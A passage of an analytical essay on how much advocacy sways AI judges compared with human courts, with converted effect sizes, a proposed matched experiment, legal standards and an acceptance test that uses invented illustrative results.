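Averaging also shrinks the apparent effect of oral argument on Supreme Court votes. Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs compared Justice Blackmun's grades for oral arguments with the votes, and Corley and Feldman later reanalysed most of the same cases. In the reanalysis, a lead of one standard deviation in grades had an effect of about 0.55 within a given case, but only about 0.29 when averaged over all the cases, many of them lopsided.

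### Replacing one advocate or swapping both

Suppose a tenant and a landlord have equally weak lawyers in an evenly balanced case, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If the tenant replaces her lawyer with a strong one and her chance rises to 73%, the gain of 23 points equals the pairwise persuadability of 0.23. If the two lawyers then switch sides, her chance falls from 73% to 27%. Swapping the lawyers therefore has twice the effect of replacing one, in both percentage points and log-odds.

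Most studies of human lawyers measure the effect of a replacement, in which the defendant gets a different lawyer and the prosecutor stays the same. The 14-point swing in Supreme Court votes measures a swap, in which the two sides trade lawyers, because it compares a lead of one standard deviation with an equal deficit. The matching figure for a replacement is about 7 points.

### The results converted

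Every row of the table below describes a replacement. "All" means bargaining, evidence, procedure and argument.

| Setting | Contrast in advocacy | Effect in percentage points | Log-odds | Channels included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis County misdemeanours | 90th percentile lawyer instead of 10th | 6 more dismissals | 0.24 | All, mostly before trial |
| Las Vegas felonies | 90th percentile lawyer instead of 10th | About 11 fewer jailed | 0.46 | All |
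| San Francisco co-defendants | Public defender instead of appointed lawyer | 3.9 fewer convicted | 0.16 | All |
| San Francisco co-defendants | Public defender instead of appointed lawyer | 1.8 fewer imprisoned | 0.27 | All |
| Philadelphia murder cases | Public defender instead of appointed lawyer | 5 to 11 fewer murder convictions | 0.2 to 0.4 | All |
| Philadelphia murder cases | Public defender instead of appointed lawyer | 15 to 16 fewer life sentences | About 1.1 | All, especially bargaining |
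| New York evictions | Offer of a lawyer instead of none | 20 fewer judgments against tenants | 0.83 | All, including attendance |
| Massachusetts unemployment appeals | Offer of a law student instead of none | 4 more wins (could be chance) | 0.21 | All except bargaining |
| U.S. Supreme Court votes | Oral argument one standard deviation better | About 7 more votes per 100 | 0.29 | Argument, mixed with the strength of the case |
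| Detective-story debates, lay judges | One side's arguments rewritten to persuade | 8.6 more decisions | 0.35 | Argument |
| AI judges, split appeals | Strongest advocate model against weakest | 13 to 41 more wins | 0.5 to 2.3 | Argument |
| AI judges, split appeals | Average over all pairs of advocate models | 8 to 20 more wins | 0.3 to 0.9 | Argument |
| AI judges, split appeals | Same advocate model, shown the original lawyers' arguments | 1 to 18 more wins | 0.04 to 0.8 | Argument, mainly substance |

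The table excludes sentence lengths and damages because they have no winner to count. The Philadelphia conversions are rough because they start from the average rates for everyone first assigned to an appointed lawyer, while the effects apply only to defendants whose lawyer depended on the clerk's count.

Percentage points and log-odds can rank effects differently. In Shem-Tov's San Francisco data, the effect on convictions is about twice as large as the effect on imprisonment in percentage points but smaller in log-odds. This is because about 61% of appointed lawyers' clients were convicted but only 8% went to prison, so the 1.8-point effect on imprisonment is large relative to the imprisonment rate.

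The choice of outcome can matter even more than the choice of scale. Calculated from Anderson and Heaton's figures, the effect of having a public defender in Philadelphia was about 1.1 for avoiding a life sentence but only 0.1 to 0.2 for avoiding conviction on any charge. A single number for the lawyer's effect would hide this difference.

The average can also hide differences between clients. Mikdash and colleagues report that going from a 10th to a 90th percentile lawyer raised dismissals by about 10 points for Black defendants. That converts to about 0.4, compared with 0.24 for all defendants.

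At face value, the gap between the strongest and weakest advocate models swayed AI judges more than the gap between good and bad lawyers swayed Travis County's courts and prosecutors. The AI figures range from about twice the Travis County figure to more than nine times it. The lowest, 0.5, is for GPT-5 nano, which probably scored low because it could not tell the arguments apart.

### Why the figures are not comparable

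A win rate measures only the product kd. The same win rate could come from a very persuadable judge hearing similar lawyers or from a stubborn judge hearing very different ones. If every lawyer in Travis County were equally good, Mikdash and colleagues would have found no effect, however persuadable the judges there were.

Advocates' skill probably varied more in one study than in the other. Lawyers on the county's misdemeanour list needed a licence and at least a year's practice in criminal law, which kept out some of the weakest. Suttle and Lillis deliberately picked advocate models of unequal persuasiveness, and GPT-4o was more than a year older than GPT-5.1. If skill follows a bell curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, and the best and worst of four randomly chosen advocates would differ by about 2.1 on average, so the two contrasts would be similar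 in size. But the four models were not a random sample, and nobody knows how much AI advocates in a real court would vary.

The cases also differed. The AI judges decided appeals that had divided real judges, while many of Travis County's charges had clear evidence. De Mot and Miceli note that where a court must find for one side or the other, spending on litigation has little effect in very weak or very strong cases. The Travis County average includes such cases, so the effect in doubtful cases could be much larger than the average. If the outcome of four charges in five were certain whoever the lawyer was, the 6-point average effect would come entirely from the remaining fifth, where it would be 30 points. If half of those remaining charges ended in dismissal on average, a 30-point effect would be about 1.2 in log-odds, well inside the range for AI judges.

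Differences in the channels have the opposite effect. Mikdash and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may be better at finding evidence that clears the client, using pretrial motions or negotiating with prosecutors, or may work harder. Most of these advantages don't require persuading a judge. Argument before an adjudicator therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the 0.24, at least on average over all charges, while the AI figures measure only the effect of argument.

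The detective-story debates avoid this problem because every reader had the same facts and only the arguments changed. Their result of 0.35 is below the AI range for the strongest advocate against the weakest. But its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.6, the readers were not judges, and the debates compared two versions of one argument rather than two advocates. That comparison is closer to the trials in which an advocate model argued against a copy of itself, where results ranged from 0.04 (GPT-5.1 arguing before Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) to 0.8 (GPT-4o arguing before DeepSeek V3.1).

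These obstacles do not all bias the comparison in the same direction, and nobody has measured their size, so the table cannot show whether AI judges are more persuadable than human ones. Researchers could remove one obstacle using the trials that Suttle and Lillis have published. Fitting a separate value of m for each of the 15 cases would show how each judge model responds within a case, without the distortion from averaging.

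### A matched experiment

Suttle and Lillis point out that studies comparing AI models with people have mostly used paid survey respondents. They call for a comparison with senior lawyers and judges, the people an AI adjudicator would replace. The most direct test would give practising judges and AI models the same cases with the same pairs of arguments, so that d and the merits were identical for both.

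The case files and arguments could be as short as those in the existing AI experiment. For each case, a computer would randomly choose which side got the stronger advocate and which argument came first. Some judges would read a strong argument for the tenant and a weak one for the landlord, while others would read the reverse. Each model would then decide the same cases from the same pairs of arguments the judges had seen.

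The arguments should come from practising lawyers as well as AI models. Otherwise the experiment would measure how judges respond to the gap in skill between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which may be very different from the gap between two local lawyers.

Researchers would also need to use separate trials to decide in advance which advocate is stronger. If they instead labelled whoever won as the stronger advocate, they would count luck as persuasion. Lawyers' ratings would be a poor basis for the choice, since the two law graduates in Suttle and Lillis's study barely agreed with each other.

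Human and AI judges might rank the advocates differently, as the graduates and the AI judges did with GPT-4o. If practising judges also disagreed with the models about who argued better, advocacy quality could not be measured on one scale, and a single k for each judge would be misleading. The experiment could detect this by checking whether the advocates finished in the same order before human and AI judges.

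The number of human judges needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose the stronger advocate wins 70% of the time when a model judges. The model can decide each pair many times, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human judges. If the true rate for human judges were 60%, about 170 independent decisions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it were 65%, about 680 would be needed.

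Decisions by the same judge, or about the same case, are not fully independent. Allowing for this might double the totals to about 340 and 1,360, though the doubling is a guess until someone collects the data. If each judge decided ten cases, the experiment would need about 35 judges to detect the larger difference and 140 to detect the smaller one. At ten minutes a case, each judge would spend less than two hours.

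Recruiting that many is feasible, since earlier experiments by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski and by Spamann each tested more than 250 judges. The totals of 35 and 140 are enough to compare one strong advocate with one weak one. Comparing four advocates in all six pairings with the same precision would take about six times as many decisions.

The number of cases matters as much as the number of judges. With only 15 cases, one unusual dispute could distort the result no matter how many people decided it. With 50, each case would get about 7 decisions in the smaller version of the experiment and 27 in the larger. Including some fairly clear cases along with the hard ones would test the model's assumption that k stays the same as the merits become more lopsided.

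The judges would still be reading short files with nothing at stake, and they could not question the lawyers. A judge who could ask the tenant's weak lawyer about last year's text message might find the missing point herself. The experiment could therefore overstate how much a poor advocate hurts a client's case in a real hearing.

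## How much persuadability to accept in an AI judge

Knowing exactly how much advocacy sways an AI judge would still leave open how much of that influence is acceptable. The question is now practical because one arbitration body already uses AI to help decide cases and some courts plan to use it in related work.

### AI in arbitration and the courts

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private hearings as an alternative to court, announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that parties could use its AI arbitrator from November of that year. The tool decides two-party construction disputes from documents alone, and only if the parties choose it. Mayer Brown's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases* (2025) explains that the association trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards, and that the limit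 to documents excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

The parties check the AI's summaries and analysis, and a human arbitrator then evaluates the case and issues the award. The association's web page, *AI Arbitrator*, advertises cost savings of 35% to 45%. By March 2026, however, the tool had not produced an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

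In June 2026 the British government announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. The court had a backlog of 80,200 cases at the end of 2025 (Computer Weekly, *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*). The assistants are meant to help with case management, listing and administration, but developers had not yet built them (New Law Journal, *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays*, 2026). The government promised controlled trials before any use in court (*AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*).

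An AI assistant can affect rulings even if a human makes every decision. Suttle told Legal Futures that a model doing "research and case analysis" shapes the decisions of the judges who rely on it (*Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*).

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it helps a court research and interpret the facts and law or apply the law to a case. Similar uses in arbitration also count, but purely administrative tools do not. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, declare the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it, but the Act sets no limit on persuadability. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the suppliers' duties to 2 December 2027.

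### Possible standards

Under the strictest standard, advocates would have no effect on the judge's decision. A tenant does not deserve to lose her home because her lawyer missed a point. Human judges can't meet this standard because they lack the time to work out every missed argument, but a program might come closer. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) describes an AI judge that would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible outcome and then choose the strongest. He doubts that such a judge would need briefs.

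Volokh still gives two reasons for letting the parties argue. An advocate program designed differently from the judge might identify something the judge missed, and litigants may have a right to present arguments even if doing so doesn't help them. If argument sometimes does help, advocates must have some effect on the judge's decisions.

A more modest standard would require an AI judge to be no more persuadable than the human it replaces. Volokh argues for comparing AI with humans in general, since a self-driving car only has to match ordinary drivers to be useful. He would choose the humans to suit the job, so an AI candidate for a supreme court would be compared with experienced appeal judges, not with the average candidate for a trial court. Replacing a human judge with an AI that met this standard would not increase the influence of advocacy, but nobody has yet tested practising judges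 and AI models on the same arguments.

Courts accept average judges partly because excellent ones are rare. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, calls judicial excellence a "tragically scarce" resource. A court can copy a program as often as needed, so scarcity is no reason to settle for an average program. This is the best argument for holding an AI judge to the standard of the best human judges, at least once a program exists that can meet it.

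Another option is to let an AI judge respond freely to new points but not to better wording. This follows from the reasons for hearing argument at all, but such a judge would still favour a landlord who can pay for more research, because he will find more good points.

Suttle and Lillis call the acceptable level of persuadability a political choice because it depends on what people expect of their justice system, especially how it should treat people who are less able to argue for themselves. Suttle himself told Legal Futures that it was undesirable for advocacy to affect outcomes as much as it did in their experiment.

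The political choice is hardest where two good things conflict, as when openness to new points also rewards the party with the better lawyer. Other limits need much less debate. For example, the limit on the effect of argument order can be close to zero, because nobody has a good reason to want a result that depends on which argument came first. PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* reports that Suttle and Lillis also want developers to measure and disclose a system's persuadability before a court uses it, which any of these standards would require.

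### Choosing a judge by its opinions

Volokh would choose an AI judge by how persuasive its written opinions are, using what he calls the Modified John Henry Test. A program and, say, ten average judges would decide the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average human judge's did.

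Volokh prefers persuasiveness to correctness as a test because experts often disagree about which answer is correct, and a reader persuaded by an opinion has concluded that it is right. He expects retired judges to be good at resisting manipulation. For disputes about facts, he would use cases where the testers know the truth, and would count the correct answers.

This test measures how well a judge persuades others, not how easily others persuade the judge. Suppose a program always rules for the side with the better lawyer and then writes an excellent opinion supporting that ruling. In hard cases, a good opinion for either side might persuade the panel, so the program could pass on all ten cases even though the quality of the lawyering had decided every one.

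The testers could expose the problem by giving the program each case twice, with the better lawyer on a different side each time, and showing the panel both opinions. If both opinions were persuasive but reached opposite results, the panel would see that the choice of lawyer had decided the case.

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that even an AI that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be relying on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and that this is undesirable in itself. Experiments that change an argument's wording while keeping its content can reveal whether a decision depends on surface patterns, but an AI that passed them would not satisfy someone who objects to correlations of any kind.

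### What the law already tolerates

American courts overturn a criminal conviction for bad lawyering only in limited circumstances. Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a defendant must usually show that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and that there is a reasonable probability the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. The Supreme Court defined a reasonable probability as one high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome, which can be less than 50%.

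Under *Strickland*, a defendant gets no remedy for having an adequate lawyer instead of a brilliant one. Courts must also assume a reasonable and impartial decision-maker and ignore the quirks of the actual judge, so a defendant can't rely on his judge having been unusually easy to sway. With an AI judge, a court could rerun the case with a competent argument in place of the bad one and see whether the result changed. That would show what this particular model would have done, not how the reasonable and impartial decision-maker assumed by *Strickland* would have ruled.

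European human rights law has a principle called equality of arms, which requires that each party have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), two campaigners with little money had defended themselves without legal aid against a libel claim by McDonald's. The European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair, even though volunteer lawyers had occasionally helped them and the judges had given them some leeway. But it said that states need not provide complete equality.

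This principle limits the gap between the parties' opportunities, not how strongly a judge responds to that gap. But the same gap does more harm when the judge is more persuadable, so a court that used a very persuadable model might have to provide more legal help to keep its hearings fair.

The law also tolerates luck in the choice of judge. Judges can face discipline for deciding a case by tossing a coin, yet most courts assign cases to judges by lot. Samaha points out that because judges differ, the outcome of some cases depends on this lottery. He defends it on the grounds that it shares out good judges fairly, respects the mix of judges that the appointments process produced, and lets researchers study how judges behave.

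The argument about fair shares does not justify a persuadable judge. Assigning judges by lottery gives rich and poor litigants the same chance of a good judge, but most people in civil disputes get only the lawyer they can afford. Defendants who receive a lawyer by rotation are closer to the situation Samaha describes.

### Whether human judges are the right benchmark

There is good reason to accept an imperfect AI judge where it would be an improvement. If a court rejects it for failing a standard that human judges also fail, a tenant whose case it would have heard goes back to a human judge, possibly after a longer wait. Critics of judging AI by the human benchmark can say that if polish sways human judges, it already causes injustice, and a new system should not copy it. Accepting an imperfect AI judge is not a reason to stop improving it once it matches human judges.

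A stronger objection is that one model may decide a great many cases. Suppose 1,000 tenants face the same misleading argument. If 100 human judges share the cases equally and ten of them fall for it, 100 tenants lose. If a single model decides every case and is equally likely to fall for it, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 lose. The expected number of losses is the same, but lawyers who discover that the argument works on the model can use it in every case the model decides. Volokh notes that human judges also share some errors because of their culture and education, but he still thinks the danger is greater with AI.

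Having several models vote would help if they made different mistakes. If each of three models had an independent 10% chance of falling for an argument, a majority would fall for it only 2.8% of the time. If they had learned the same weakness from similar training data, voting would not help.

Advocates could also rehearse. Volokh warns that if anyone can run the judge program, a litigant could try thousands of versions of an argument and submit the one that works best. Suppose a case is evenly balanced and rewording an argument shifts the log-odds of winning up or down with a standard deviation of 0.3. A party that tested 10 versions and used the best would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 61%, and one that tested 1,000 would raise it to about 73%. These figures assume that the party can measure each version's effect exactly and that its opponent does not rehearse.

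The American Arbitration Association already sells something like rehearsal, a "Resolution Simulator" that gives one party a non-binding simulated decision, according to BriefGlance's *AAA's AI Arbitration Platform Wins Awards, Signals Shift in Dispute Resolution*. It could help a party settle a weak case, but if it behaves like the AI arbitrator, it could also help the party find the most effective wording.

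Access to the judge in advance can be useful. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) imagines a country whose AI judge also gives advisory opinions. Before trying to evict a tenant, a landlord could ask whether a text message counts as written notice. Courts could allow such questions but limit how many versions of an argument a party may test on the judge.

Secrecy would make rehearsal harder, but it would also stop outsiders from looking for faults. The ability to test a program thoroughly is one of the best arguments for using AI judges. A human judge who received the same case twice, with only the lawyers changed, would probably notice, but a program can decide each version with no memory of the other. Testers can repeat this hundreds of times before a court adopts the program, and again after every update.

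Cheap AI advocacy might also narrow the gap in representation between richer and poorer parties. Volokh thinks even a fairly bad AI lawyer may be better than none for people who can't afford anything else. But wealthier parties could pay for a stronger model and more rehearsal. A court could reduce that advantage by giving both sides the same advocate program, although parties who wanted something better could still buy it.

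### A floor as well as a ceiling

If the only requirement were a limit on persuadability, a program that ruled against every tenant who had sent a text message would pass, and perhaps so would one as confused as GPT-5 nano. An AI judge should therefore also have to respond to good arguments a minimum proportion of the time.

A minimum level of persuadability also matters for how the law develops. Posner and Saran note that human judges sometimes depart from formal rules for moral or practical reasons, and that these departures may help the law develop and the public accept it. If so, they write, a model that applies rules strictly could endanger the rule of law. Lawyers often propose such departures, so a judge who never responded to their arguments could leave a bad rule in place indefinitely.

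The minimum level of persuadability should apply only to good arguments, because a model that changed its answer whenever it read something new would be very persuadable but a poor judge.

### An acceptance test

Suppose a housing tribunal is considering an AI judge. Experienced lawyers prepare 200 case files, based on the tribunal's ordinary work, for each of four tests:

- **Form.** Both sides make the same points in both versions. The tenant's argument is clear and the landlord's is clumsy in one version, and the reverse is true in the other. The testers count how often the result changes.
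- **Order.** The testers reverse the order of the arguments and again count changes.
- **Unsound point.** One side adds a point that the lawyers agree is wrong. The testers count how often it changes the result in that side's favour.
- **Decisive point.** One side makes a point that the lawyers agree should win the case, such as the earlier text message to which the landlord responded by sending a plumber. The testers count how often that side still loses.

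The model decides each version nine times, and the majority result counts. This prevents most ordinary variation between runs from looking like an effect of the argument. The tribunal would have to use the same procedure in real cases.

The table gives possible limits and invented results for two models.

| Test | Highest acceptable rate | Most failures allowed in 200 files | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
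| Form | 5% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Order | 5% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Unsound point | 5% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Decisive point | 10% | 12 | 9 | 61 |

The pass marks are stricter than the limits because a model could do well by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 5% has only about a 3% chance of four or fewer failures in 200 files, and a model with a true rate of 10% has about the same chance of meeting a pass mark of 12 failures.

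Model B is harder to persuade than Model A on every test, so a single persuadability score would rank it higher. But Model B fails because it ignores a decisive point in about 30% of cases, while Model A passes.

Politicians who preferred the human benchmark could give the same files to practising judges and replace the 5% and 10% with the judges' rates. The test sets no limit on how often the lawyer with more good points wins. Public debate would have to settle that, along with how much legal help to give the weaker side. The testers should also let a team of lawyers rehearse on a copy of the model, since real parties may do so.

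Reversing the order of the arguments changed at least 11% of results in all 20 set-ups that Suttle and Lillis tested, so none came close to the limit for order. But the study used split appeals and compared single runs, so the same models might do better on routine cases with a majority vote over several runs. In the meantime, a court could have a model decide each case in both orders and send it to a human if the results differed. At a rate of 11%, a human would decide about one case in nine.

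### Stakes, appeals and human review

A 5% limit on how often the polish of the advocacy changes the result might be acceptable for a small construction dispute in which both companies chose an AI arbitrator. In 10,000 evictions, that limit would allow up to 500 results to depend on polish. A tribunal might therefore want a limit of 2% for evictions, and a lower one for any case that could send a person to prison. Stricter limits need more testing. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a model must get through at least 59 case files without polish changing a result. A 2% limit requires 149 files, and a 0.5% limit requires 598.

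A good appeal system could justify looser limits. Suppose polished advocacy causes 5% of cases to be decided wrongly. If the losers appeal half of those cases and the appeal court corrects four-fifths of the errors it hears, 3% of all cases remain wrong. However, a tenant whose lawyer argued badly may not get good advice about appealing, and appeal courts usually refuse to consider a point that nobody raised earlier. Volokh also questions the value of an appeal from one AI program to much the same program, which would probably repeat the mistake.

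Human review helps only if the reviewer can see what the AI missed. An arbitrator who reads only the AI's summary, and not the parties' own submissions, may not notice that the AI overlooked a decisive point. The American Arbitration Association reduces this risk by letting the parties correct the AI's analysis. But a party with a careful lawyer will probably make better corrections, so advocacy could influence the result at that stage too.

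A proposed answer can also influence the reviewer, much as suggested numbers influence judges. The EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to help its human overseers stay aware that they may rely on it too much. A Canadian court has already set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors.

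The planned Crown Court assistants should face a similar test if they ever summarise arguments for judges. Testers could give an assistant the same decisive point in a clear submission and in a clumsy one, and count how often its summary of each includes the point.
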